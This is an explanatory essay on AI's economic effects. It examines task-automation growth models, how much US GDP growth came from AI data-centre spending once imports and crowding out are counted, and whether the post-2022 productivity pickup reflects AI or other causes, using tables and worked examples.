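Several recent models are mainly about work that machines can't yet do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so an economy gains by handing tasks to machines. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating the others. *Why Economists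 and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes their projections that AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula shows how much depends on the tasks that remain. With their middling assumption about how well one task can replace another, and unlimited machine effort on every automated task, output rises as follows:

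| Share of tasks still left to people | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times |

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth won't accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that limit it, because most of the gain comes from automating the last of them. The growth rate also depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. A hundredfold rise takes about 18 years at 30% a year, but spread over fifty years it is growth of under 10% a year.

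*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and colleagues in which output can still grow toward infinity despite such bottlenecks if automation moves fast enough. *GATE* (2025) models automation with one fixed number for how well AI and human work substitute for each other, but acknowledges that the real pattern is likely to be more complex and to change over time.

The growth record before 1900 can't settle how fast automation must go. The feedback loop in that period added people, who could do every kind of work. Even if Kremer read the record correctly, it is evidence about workers who can do every task, and AI that does half of all tasks is a different case.

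## How much of recent US GDP growth came from AI spending

Forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI doing people's work. The more common claim, that AI already produces most American growth, refers to company spending on data centres, chips and software. GDP counts spending on a data centre while it is being built, whether or not anyone later uses it.

The best-known estimate is that AI spending accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that figure, but he doesn't think growth would have stopped without the spending. Economists at Goldman Sachs put the contribution for the whole of 2025 at about zero. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from imports.

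### How a data centre enters GDP

GDP is the value of what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up what people buy, then correcting for trade:

$$\text{GDP} = \text{consumption} + \text{investment} + \text{government purchases} + \text{exports} - \text{imports}$$

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, $40 of it on American builders and materials and $60 on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $60, so GDP rises by $40. Imports are subtracted to remove the foreign production included in the investment figure, not because buying from abroad makes the country poorer.

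Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, distinguish the boost to demand from the contribution to GDP, and both from the AI services that data centres later produce. In the example, demand rises by $100 and GDP by $40, while the value of the services depends on what customers buy. Construction also need not raise output per hour, because the builders' hours rise along with GDP.

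The real import share is probably close to the one in the example. The fullest account of the spending is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). According to their figures, as reported in 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), planned investment in new data centres rose from nearly $300 billion in 2024 to more than $1 trillion in 2025. In their middle scenario, spending reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion, or over 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027. They estimate that about half of the spending goes on imports.

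AI spending's contribution to GDP growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. Morgan Stanley expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies and their newer rivals to rise from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. In a $30 trillion economy, the 2027 increase equals 2.4% of GDP and the 2028 increase only 0.4%. If half of the spending goes on imports, it would add 1.2 points to growth in 2027 and 0.2 in 2028, and less if some of the data centres are abroad.

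### The main estimates

Furman explained his figure in an interview, Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*. Several press reports covered Goldman's estimates, including 方 (2026), *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點*, and Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The research firm Morningstar disputed one of Goldman's estimates in *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows*. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gave his own estimate in the firm's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*.

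| Estimate | Period | Contribution of AI spending to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About zero |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 points, or 0.6 with better measurement |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | About 0.1 points |
| Slok | Three quarters, apparently the first three of 2026 | 1.3 points, about 65% of growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2027 (forecast) | 0.6 points, or 0.2 without semiconductors |

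Furman added up spending in two categories of the national accounts, information processing equipment and software. Fortune (2025) reported that they made up only 4% of GDP, and Furman calculated that the rest of the economy grew at 0.1%. An item's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate. These figures therefore imply that GDP was growing by about 1.3% a year and spending in the two categories by about 30%, since 4% of 30% is 1.2 points. Furman did not deduct imported chips.

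The 92% share is also high because the economy was growing slowly. If GDP had been growing at 3%, the same 1.2 points would have been 40% of growth. A share can exceed 100% when other items subtract from growth. Suppose AI spending adds 1.2 points, consumer spending adds 0.9, and falling housing investment and other items subtract 1.1. GDP then grows by 1%, and AI spending accounts for 120% of growth and consumer spending for 90%. Contributions in percentage points are therefore safer to compare than shares.

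Slok's 1.3 points cover three quarters, so they equal about 1.7 points at an annual rate. Software and computers contributed the most. If his figure, like Furman's, doesn't subtract imports, and half of the spending went abroad, the net contribution was about 0.65 points, or a third of the roughly 2% that GDP grew over the three quarters. The deduction for imports should be smaller for software, because Americans write much of the software that American firms buy.

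Goldman's figure for 2025 is so low because its economists concluded that imports had cancelled out the investment. Morningstar replied that Goldman's calculation leaves out the buildings and non-computer equipment in data centres, as well as AI services that the national accounts count as software investment. Morningstar's 0.4 points include these, and it adds a further 0.2 points for computer equipment that it thinks the official statistics miss.

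Missing some investment can reduce measured GDP by a larger proportion. If statisticians record all $60 of imports in the example but only $80 of the $100 of investment, they credit the data centre with $20 of GDP, half the true amount. Goldman similarly says the investment statistics undercount semiconductors, and its 2027 forecast triples when it includes them.

Goldman estimated AI investment in 2026 at nearly $600 billion, almost 2% of GDP. 方 reports that this adds about 0.1 points to growth because most of the money goes on imported chips and servers. But 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026), which covers the bank's August report, gives 0.1 points as the amount by which indirect effects reduce the contribution. In both accounts, Goldman considers the contribution small.

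### What the official data can show

Deloitte credits technology investment with about half of growth since 2025, but acknowledges that no official series measures AI spending. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another note by Federal Reserve staff, provides the closest substitute for 2026. It adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, using official data up to the first quarter of 2026, then includes net exports of computers and parts.

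Trade figures don't show whether a business or a household bought an imported computer. The Fed staff therefore count only a fraction of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in total imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imports $60 of capital goods for every $40 of consumer goods, they count 60% of computer imports.

They find that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. The net contribution varied widely by quarter because sharp rises in imports offset much of the investment. An analyst can therefore get a high or low number depending on which quarter they choose.

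The categories also include a lot that isn't AI, such as ordinary office computers and power lines for factories. Company accounts have the same problem. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the value of Amazon's property and equipment, much of which is for warehouses and deliveries. Some researchers instead extend the trend from before 2023 and count everything above it as AI. The answer then depends on the baseline, and Soto and colleagues warn that this method becomes less reliable as other trends build up.

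### Why subtracting AI spending doesn't give the economy without AI

Furman called his 92% a mechanical accounting exercise, not an estimate of how much growth would have been lost without the boom. Without the data centres, he said, the country would have imported less, and interest rates would probably have been lower, leading to more building of other kinds. On the other hand, rising share prices had encouraged people to spend. Weighing these effects, he guessed that the boom accounted for roughly half of growth.

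The data centre in the example added $40 to GDP. Its net effect on GDP depends on how the money, builders and power would otherwise have been used. The losses below are invented, and each row includes the losses above it.

| What the data centre displaces | Net effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +$40 |
| $20 of housing that the same builders would have put up | +$20 |
| $15 of equipment, $5 of it imported, that other firms cancel because borrowing costs more | +$10 |
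| A $10 factory extension that can't get a power connection | $0 |

The data centre would still count for $40 in the accounts in every row. The effect on GDP also depends on what the spending displaces. If the other firms had cancelled $15 of imported laptops, the cancellations would not have lowered GDP, because the laptops would have been made abroad.

Economists call this displacement crowding out. According to 财联社, Goldman estimated in August that AI investment crowds out about $50 billion of other spending in 2026. That is a twelfth of the $600 billion, but about 0.16% of GDP, which is large compared with a net contribution of 0.1 percentage points.

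The case that AI spending crowded out other activity seems weakest in construction. Data centres had reached 9% of private non-residential construction, but subsidised factory building was falling at the same time, which freed workers and materials. Goldman's economists saw few signs of a national shortage.

They also found little effect on borrowing. AI-related borrowers issued nearly a quarter of investment-grade bonds, yet other companies paid close to the smallest premium on record over government borrowing costs. But AI could push up interest rates for everyone, including the government, without changing that premium, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concludes that data-centre investment does push rates up, but that lower housing investment offsets the effect for now. Interest rates were already high for other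 reasons and had hurt housing, so its weakness may have made room for data centres rather than resulted from them.

Companies fund some of their AI spending by redirecting money from other uses. The largest cloud companies paid for much of their AI investment by buying back fewer of their own shares, which does not directly reduce GDP. Surveys of firms that use AI services suggest that about two thirds of their spending on these services comes from cutting other costs.

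Crowding out can also reduce later growth without affecting this year's GDP. The Richmond Fed cites research that found leading young AI researchers have been moving from universities to company laboratories, where they produce less novel exploratory work.

Higher share prices, by contrast, raise AI's contribution to growth. If the boom adds $200 to the value of households' shares for every $100 spent on data centres, and households spend three cents of each extra dollar, consumption rises by $6. This counts as consumer spending in the national accounts, so an estimate based on investment alone leaves it out.

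### Chip prices, tariffs and interest rates

Dollar totals overstate the growth in equipment when prices are rising. If the price of memory chips doubles and a company's spending on them rises from $50 to $100, it buys the same number of chips and real investment doesn't change. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip, and much of the extra money therefore goes abroad.

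Buyers outside the AI industry pay the higher prices too. According to Fed staff figures reported by 金融界, prices for a group of consumer goods that includes video, audio and computer equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for the previous three years. Software prices also contributed, possibly because companies were charging for new AI features. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the effects were large enough to raise headline inflation. Households that pay more for laptops or electricity have less to spend on other things. ABC News' *Massive AI buildout poses inflation threat as consumers pay more for electricity* (2026) covers the effect on electricity prices.

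If the Federal Reserve responds to inflation by keeping interest rates higher to offset the extra demand, spending on houses and cars falls. Morningstar points out that the main effect of AI spending might then be higher interest rates, not higher GDP. With a complete offset, the counterfactual contribution would be zero, even though the contribution measured in the national accounts would still be 0.4 points.

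Tariffs confound the early 2025 figures in particular. Investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 122.4% in the first quarter and 50.3% in the second, a total rise of about 35% in six months. The Washington think tank CEPR thought firms were probably buying ahead of tariff increases. Some of those purchases would otherwise have been made later, and some had nothing to do with AI, so part of Furman's 92% may reflect trade policy. Because many of the computers were imported, the rush distorted the gross figure much more than the net one.

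### What would make the spending raise productivity later

A finished data centre adds to output only if people use it for something worth more than its cost. The rental method that Jorgenson and Griliches applied to capital gives a rough threshold. Suppose the $60 of servers lose 25% of their value in a year, the $40 building loses 3%, and the interest rate is 5%. In its first year the data centre must then earn

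$$(60 \times 0.30) + (40 \times 0.08) \approx 21$$

dollars after paying for power and staff. If customers pay that much and gain exactly that much output, the gain counts as capital deepening, and anything more counts as TFP growth. If the data centre earns only $5, the owners have lost money and the country has little to show for the work.

According to 金融界, Fed staff judge AI's effect on productivity so far to be small. They think lasting gains require firms to build AI into their core production, reorganise, automate more tasks and pay for training. Most firms use AI in a few functions such as marketing and IT, and relatively little in research and development, where it might do most for long-run growth.

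The spending also has to turn into working data centres. Delivery times for some gas turbines have risen from two years to more than five, and some local governments have restricted projects because of their demand for power and water.

Overbuilding is the other risk. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* describes a Federal Reserve note that compares the boom with the 1990s, when companies laid optical fibre that had little productive use at the time. By that note's measure, investment in equipment and intellectual property rose by 0.8 percentage points as a share of GDP between 2024 and early 2026, to slightly below its 2000 peak. Morningstar argues that a crash wouldn't make the technology useless, since railroads and the internet both raised productivity after ruining many investors. But fibre and track last for decades, so they could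 still be used when demand caught up. At the rate of decline assumed above, servers lose more than two thirds of their value in four years, so firms would have to find good uses for them quickly.

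## Did AI raise US productivity after 2022

Data centres add to GDP as soon as construction begins, but AI raises productivity only if people use it to get more done per hour. Output per hour has grown faster since 2022 than in the decade before, and many commentators credit AI. But as in the earlier cases, other things were changing at the same time, above all the economy's recovery from the pandemic.

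### How large the pickup is

Estimates of the pickup in US productivity growth range from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The lowest is from Chad Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, and the highest is from *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin. Philip Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a figure near the top of the range. The figures in Davis's Dallas Fed article, *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, and the official Bureau of Labor Statistics figures fall in between.

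| Growth in output per hour, % a year | Before | Since | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çakır Melek and Miller | 1.2 (2010–19) | 2.5 (mid-2022 to mid-2025) | 1.3 |
| CSIS | 1.3 (2013–19) | 2.4 (since 2022) | 1.1 |
| Davis | 1.6 (five years before the pandemic) | 2.4 (since the start of 2024) | 0.8 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.5 (2007–19) | 2.3 (since the end of 2019) | 0.8 |
| Economic Innovation Group | 1.5 (2010s) | 2.2 (since mid-2022) | 0.7 |

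Estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. Output per hour jumped after the 2008 financial crisis because firms cut jobs faster than output fell, so average growth measured from 2007 tends to be higher than average growth measured from 2010.

The start of the recent period matters too. Measured output per hour rose steeply early in the pandemic and then fell back. Syverson attributes most of this swing to changes in who was working and how hard they worked, and he starts counting in mid-2022. If the swing wasn't quite over by then, his 2.2% includes some rebound. Counting from the end of 2019 avoids that problem but includes almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

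In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.6%, hours by 0.2% and output per hour by 2.4%. The November estimate of growth in output per hour, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. That revision is almost half the size of the pickup Syverson discusses.

Two commentators who looked at the data a few months apart reached opposite conclusions. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, reported productivity growth of 2.9% in the year to the first quarter and a trend of 2.5%, the highest since the boom that ended in 2005. He estimated the trend with a smoothing formula whose latest values depend heavily on the last few quarters. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, found growth of about 2% in the year to the second quarter, only slightly above the 2004 to 2019 trend, and concluded that the excitement over AI was mostly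 about the future.

### The case for AI

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes why Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve, thinks the gains have begun to arrive. In February 2026 the government cut its estimate of the jobs employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. GDP had still grown at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average for the decade, and wrote that the US was moving from investing in AI into a "harvest phase".

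The 2.7% estimate of productivity growth in 2025 was probably too high, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics later put growth in output per hour at 2.2%. The job figures are also weak evidence about causes. Employers added about 1.3 million fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2024, which is 0.8% of a payroll of roughly 160 million. If output grew at the same rate in both years, output per worker would have grown 0.8 points faster in 2025. Hiring could have slowed because AI let firms manage with fewer people or because they already had too many. Brynjolfsson himself wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend.

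The information sector, which includes publishers, broadcasters, telephone companies and data centres, gives better evidence because it uses AI more than almost any other sector. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy.

But the sector's output per worker had already been growing by 7.7% a year since 2010, so only the 6 points above that rate are new. If the sector is about 5% of GDP, those 6 points added 0.3 points to national growth. Part of that contribution may be capital deepening, because a new data centre produces a lot of output with very few employees.

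Davis looked at information, finance and professional services, the three sectors whose tasks AI is best able to do. Their output per hour has grown by 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy, and they produced 40% of the national gain. If they had grown only as fast as the other sectors, national productivity growth would have been about 1.9% a year instead of 2.4%. So AI can have added at most about half a percentage point a year, unless it has also raised productivity in the other sectors.

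### When the acceleration began

The faster growth in these estimates starts several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Syverson points out that AI investment was still small relative to the economy then, and concludes that AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also think the pickup mostly came before generative AI had spread.

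Adoption figures support them. By the Census Bureau's survey, as Fleming reports it, 10% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in October 2025. The share had risen by 4.0 percentage points in the previous year and by 2.3 in the year before that, which puts it at 3.7% in October 2023. If those firms were of average size, each would have had to add 19 points to its own productivity growth to raise the national rate by 0.7. Larger firms adopt AI more often, but even if the adopters had made up a tenth of the economy, they would have needed an extra 7 points a year. (In April 2026 the survey's figure was 19.8%, but by then the Census Bureau was asking about use in any business function, so the two numbers aren't comparable.)

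This objection concerns how the pickup started, and AI could still be helping to sustain it. Syverson allows for this, noting that by 2025 AI investment was large enough to be unmistakable in the national accounts. Davis found that productivity growth outside the three exposed sectors has been falling since it peaked in 2023. That is roughly what we would expect if something else caused the first burst and AI then began to take over as the source of growth, but the first burst could also be fading with nothing replacing it.

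### Firms with more workers than they needed

Luck thinks the first burst of productivity growth came mostly from firms shedding labour they had hoarded through 2020 and 2021. By his estimates, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19, while output growth hardly changed. That slowdown is large enough to account for the whole rise in measured TFP growth. Capital also grew more slowly, which he finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labour-saving technology.

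A shop that needs nine assistants keeps ten through a bad year. When it lets one go, sales stay the same and output per hour rises by 11%, although the staff are no better at selling.

Labour-saving technology would also give firms the same output from fewer hours, so Luck compared industries. He found that hours later slowed the most in industries that had held on to workers the most through 2021. The result held when he added each of six measures of AI exposure to the regression, and none of the six predicted where hours would slow.

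This is the best evidence for any of the rival explanations, but the regression may exaggerate the link between hoarding and the later slowdown. If Luck measured both from hours around 2021, an error in that year's hours would affect both. For example, if an industry always uses 100 hours but a survey records 103 for 2021, the industry will seem to have hoarded 3% extra labor and then released it, even though its hours never changed.

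A one-off release of hoarded labour could plausibly account for a year or two of the faster growth, but four years is harder to believe. For it to add 0.7 to 1.1 points a year from mid-2022 to the third quarter of 2026, firms across the economy would have had to start with 3% to 5% more labour than they needed. That seems like a lot for 2022, when employers had just reported a record number of vacancies.

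### Getting more out of existing buildings and machines

Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that companies are producing more per hour because they are using the capital they already own more heavily, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason*. His examples are longer factory production runs, fuller hotels and busier server racks. He notes that labour productivity is up but total factor productivity (TFP) has changed little.

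The San Francisco Fed's utilization-adjusted TFP series, which uses the kind of correction that Basu, Fernald and Kimball developed, gives an even lower figure. CSIS reports that it grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5%. The difference must come from capital deepening, a more skilled workforce and higher utilization. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for 2025, the first two together added 1.3 points. If they added about the same in the San Francisco Fed's accounts, higher utilization supplied about 1.1 points, nearly half of the growth in output per hour.

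Firms can't keep running their machines harder every year. If utilization is adding that much, growth in output per hour will slow once firms reach their limit, even if AI keeps improving.

Syverson seems to contradict this in a footnote, where he writes that TFP follows the same pattern as labour productivity, with slow growth in the 2010s and faster growth since 2022. Both can be true, because official TFP growth isn't adjusted for utilization. Official TFP grew 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, compared with about 0.4% a year from 2005 to 2019. So TFP growth has picked up before the adjustment, but over the latest year the adjustment removes nearly all of it.

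The adjusted figure is less decisive than it looks, because it covers a single year of a volatile series and the correction assumes that the past link between hours and effort still holds. The hoarding and utilization explanations also overlap, so their effects shouldn't be added together. When a shop lays off one of its ten assistants, for example, the other nine get busier.

Tedeschi's server rack example has a different problem. If AI chips run for more hours a day because more customers want AI, the correction classes the extra hours as utilization, even though AI may be helping those customers produce more. His factory example is weak because the productivity gains aren't in manufacturing, where output per hour fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has risen by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019.

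### Fewer immigrants and more new firms

Lower immigration could raise measured productivity by reducing the number of workers in low-productivity jobs. If 1% of the workforce leaves and those workers had been half as productive as the average, average productivity rises by about 0.5%.

The other way is a possible error in the statistics. Fleming explains that many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they send to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but leave them out of their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. Once a year, the Bureau adjusts the headcounts to match the insurance records. If more workers are missing from those records than before, the adjustment removes hours that people actually worked, which makes output per hour look too high.

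The size of this error is unknown, but recent revisions have gone in the direction Fleming's account predicts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left its output estimates unchanged. Together with a rise in the fourth quarter, this lifted average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Much of the revision may be correct, because employers were hiring fewer people than the first estimates suggested.

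Lower immigration is a poor explanation for the start of the pickup. Immigration was unusually high in 2022 and 2023, when productivity growth had already risen, and policy tightened sharply only in 2025. Lower immigration could therefore have raised measured productivity growth in 2025 and 2026, but not earlier.

The rise in business formation and job switching fits the dates of the productivity pickup better than AI does, but nobody has measured its effect well enough to say how much of the pickup it explains. Americans started many more businesses during the pandemic and changed jobs more often. Syverson notes that this activity matches the start of the acceleration, but doesn't estimate its effect. It could raise productivity by moving people into better jobs. In an invented example, if an extra 2% of workers each year move to firms where they produce 20% more, output per worker grows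 0.4 percentage points faster.

### Comparing industries

Economists have also looked for AI's effect by checking whether productivity has risen most in the industries that use AI most. Some of these tests have found a link and others have not, partly because some measure whether productivity in those industries is growing quickly and others measure whether its growth has sped up.

Suppose a software industry grew by 6% a year before AI and still does, while a building industry's growth rose from 0% to 1%. If the software firms use AI and the builders don't, comparing current growth rates gives an estimated AI effect of plus 5 percentage points a year, while comparing the changes in growth gives minus 1. Neither number is a reliable measure of AI's effect, but the first is certainly misleading, because the software industry was already growing 6 points faster before it had AI. Researchers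 call this the problem of prior trends.

Çakır Melek and Miller first compared each industry's productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025 with the share of its firms using AI. On their fitted line, productivity grew by about 1.8% a year in an industry where 5% of firms used AI and by about 5.8% where 25% did. Adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries (R² = 0.19). They then compared adoption with the change since 2010–19 in each industry's contribution to national growth, which depends on its size as well as its productivity. Adoption accounted for only 3% of the variation in that change. Manufacturing's contribution had risen by more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use less AI.

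Their bulletin also explains why a few industries can change the results so much. When they ranked industries from the weakest contribution to the strongest, those making up the bottom 64% of the economy added nothing on balance, so the other 36% accounted for all of the 2.5% annual growth.

Syverson also compared changes, subtracting each sector's contribution in 2007–19 from its contribution in 2019–25 and comparing the difference with the sector's AI adoption in 2025. Sectors that used more AI had improved more, but the correlation was weak enough to be chance, largely because retailing had improved a great deal while using little AI. Without retailing, the correlation more than doubled, and chance became a much less likely explanation. Syverson rightly warns against relying on this, since dropping the most awkward case from a couple of dozen can often strengthen a result.

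In his CSIS analysis, Luck tried six measures of AI exposure, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity had accelerated through 2024, the last year with detailed industry data. Tedeschi found that industries with high AI adoption have faster productivity growth, but Axios reports that they already did before the pandemic, when few people used large language models. Soto and colleagues sorted sectors into three groups by AI exposure. The most exposed group grew fastest, but the trends in all three have been fairly steady over time.

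Davis found a strong link in the US between a sector's AI exposure and its growth since 2024, but he compared growth rates rather than changes in them, so prior trends could explain the link. To address this, he looked at Europe. People in the European Union use Claude about half as much per head as Americans, and there he found no link between exposure and growth. Among European countries, the link was stronger where people used Claude more, and the US fit the same pattern.

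This comparison rules out the possibility that the exposed sectors are growing fast everywhere. But a country with a strong technology industry will probably both use more AI and have a fast-growing information sector, and American technology firms were pulling ahead of European ones long before 2022. Calculating the same lines for 2015 to 2019 would help, because if the US already stood out then, AI use didn't cause the difference.

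Economists at the agency that compiles GDP used a standard method for removing prior trends. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, compared the quarter of sectors that use AI most with all the others, before and after 2021. The calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{heavy users}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{others}}$$

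If heavy users of AI went from 2% growth to 3% and the others from 1% to 1.5%, the estimated effect of AI would be half a percentage point. Subtracting the earlier growth removes any lead that the heavy users already had, as long as that lead would have stayed the same without AI.

The study's baseline result was that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs. The results weakened when the study assumed a different date for AI becoming widespread. The baseline's "after" period was also very early, covering 2022 and 2023, when only about 5% of companies reported using AI. If heavy users pulled ahead that soon, something other than generative AI probably helped them.

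| Test | Productivity | AI measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Growth, late 2023 to mid-2025 | Share of firms using AI | Higher with more AI use, R-squared 0.19 |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Change in contribution since 2010–19 | Share of firms using AI | Almost no link, R-squared 0.03 |
| Economic Innovation Group | Change in contribution, 2007–19 to 2019–25 | Share of firms using AI, weighted by employment | Positive, could be chance, depends on retailing |
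| CSIS | Acceleration through 2024 | Six measures of exposure | No link |
| Axios (Tedeschi) | Growth before and after the pandemic | AI adoption | Positive in both periods |
| Davis | Growth since 2024 | Tasks that AI could do | Positive in the US, no link in the EU |
| Highfill and Samuels | Change after 2021 | Top quarter of sectors by AI use | Positive, but weaker with a different start date |

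The clearly positive results mostly come from tests of growth rates. Once researchers allow for how fast each industry was already growing, the link between AI and productivity becomes weak, fragile or undetectable. In the information sector, for example, more than half of last year's 13.7% growth matches the sector's average since 2010.

### The odds that a high-growth period has begun

Abdelrahman and Foerster at the San Francisco Fed asked whether the US has entered a period of high productivity growth, whatever the cause. Their model assumes that the economy is always in one of two states, or "regimes", with either high or low average growth. The economy tends to stay in the same state for years, and quarterly growth varies widely around the average. From the quarterly figures, the model calculates the probability that the economy is in each state.

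Based on data up to the end of 2025, the estimated probability that the US was in the high state was about 57% using labour productivity and 21% using utilization-adjusted TFP.

A simplified example shows why the model's estimate can't be more certain. Suppose growth averages 3% a year in the high state and 1.5% in the low one, and that individual quarters typically miss the average by 3 points in either direction. A quarter of 3% growth is then only 13% more likely in the high state than in the low one. Raising the probability of the high state from 20% to 57% would take about 13 such quarters. If growth averaged 2.4% instead, 13 quarters would raise the probability only to 26%, because 2.4% is close to the midpoint. Recent growth of 2.2% to 2.5% is hard to classify for the same reason, since it falls between the rates of the 2010s and the late 1990s.

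Labour productivity gives a higher probability of a boom than TFP does (57% against 21%) because it includes capital deepening. Abdelrahman and Foerster suggest that companies may be investing now in expectation of a boom that hasn't yet reached TFP. To see whether the 1990s looked like this at the time, they reran the model using only data up to 1997. Both probabilities were rising in 1996 and 1997, and the one based on labour productivity was again higher, but neither made a boom certain. Abdelrahman and Foerster take this as a reason for cautious optimism, and add that the figures economists had in 1997 were even rougher.

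The rerun shows that a real boom can look uncertain early on, but not how often uncertain signs lead to a boom. Estimating that would require rerunning the model at dates when no boom followed. The obvious choice is 2010, when output per hour had just jumped because firms had cut so many jobs, and a decade of slow productivity growth followed. If the model would also have given a probability near 57% then, its current reading is very weak evidence of a boom.

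Luck doubts the comparison with the 1990s for another reason. From 1995 to 2000 output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. Recently output growth has stayed the same while growth in hours has slowed, which he thinks looks more like the recovery after 2009. But the American workforce is now growing much more slowly than in the 1990s. If hours grow by 2% a year, productivity growth of 3% gives output growth of 5%, but if hours don't grow at all, it gives only 3%. Steady output growth is therefore weaker evidence against a productivity boom than it seems.

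### What these tests could have detected

A test that compares industries can miss an AI effect that is large enough to matter nationally. Suppose 20% of firms use AI in ten leading industries and 5% use it in ten others, all of equal size, and that AI makes its users 10% more productive over two years. National productivity growth rises by about 0.6 points a year, which is most of Syverson's pickup. Productivity in the leading industries grows only about 0.75 points a year faster than in the others.

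Industries' growth rates change a lot from one period to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. If those changes typically differ by 2.5 points between industries, the gap between the two groups would have to be about 2.2 points a year to pass the usual statistical test. A gap of 0.75 points would usually be indistinguishable from chance. Luck's claim that his results rule out effects big enough to move whole industries by 2024 is therefore fair, but smaller effects could still add up to a good part of the pickup.

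His data also end too early to show much about recent AI. About 6% of firms used AI in production in late 2024, as measured by the old Census question. Fleming cites MIT research on the large companies in the S&P 500, which found that in 2025 half of the technology firms had integrated AI deeply into their business, but fewer than 6% of the others had. Another 48% of the non-technology firms had reached an advanced pilot, which may raise productivity later but adds costs in the meantime.

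Executives describe the same stage. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, mostly through subscriptions. The typical firm had added little capital, so the capital deepening in the national figures may have occurred mainly at the companies that own the data centres. Fortune (2026) describes a St Louis Fed study in which companies mentioned AI gains on earnings calls, but the national data didn't yet show them. Companies have reason to talk up AI to investors, so these calls are weaker evidence than measured output would be.

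Some of AI's effect on productivity might not appear in the data researchers examine. Soto and colleagues note that when one industry buys AI from another, the benefit can spread across many sectors' figures. In services, statisticians often infer output from revenue, so if AI lets a law firm do the same work for a lower fee, measured output can fall unless the price index captures the lower fee. They also point out that experiments tend to measure a single task. A programmer who writes code 10% faster may ship no more software if the testing team is already overloaded.

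None of this is evidence that AI has had a large effect. The tests are consistent with AI adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth since about 2024, but they are too imprecise to reliably distinguish that from zero. A full point a year looks unlikely, since it would probably have shown up more clearly in the industries that use AI most.

Better evidence should come when firms start hiring normally again. If the recent gains came from firms using hoarded labour and running machines harder, growth in output per hour should then slow towards 1.5% a year. If they came from AI, output per hour should keep growing quickly, and the sectors most exposed to AI should pull further ahead of the rest than they did before 2022. Hours grew by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so normal hiring has not yet resumed.

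## How ten-year forecasts of AI's effect are built

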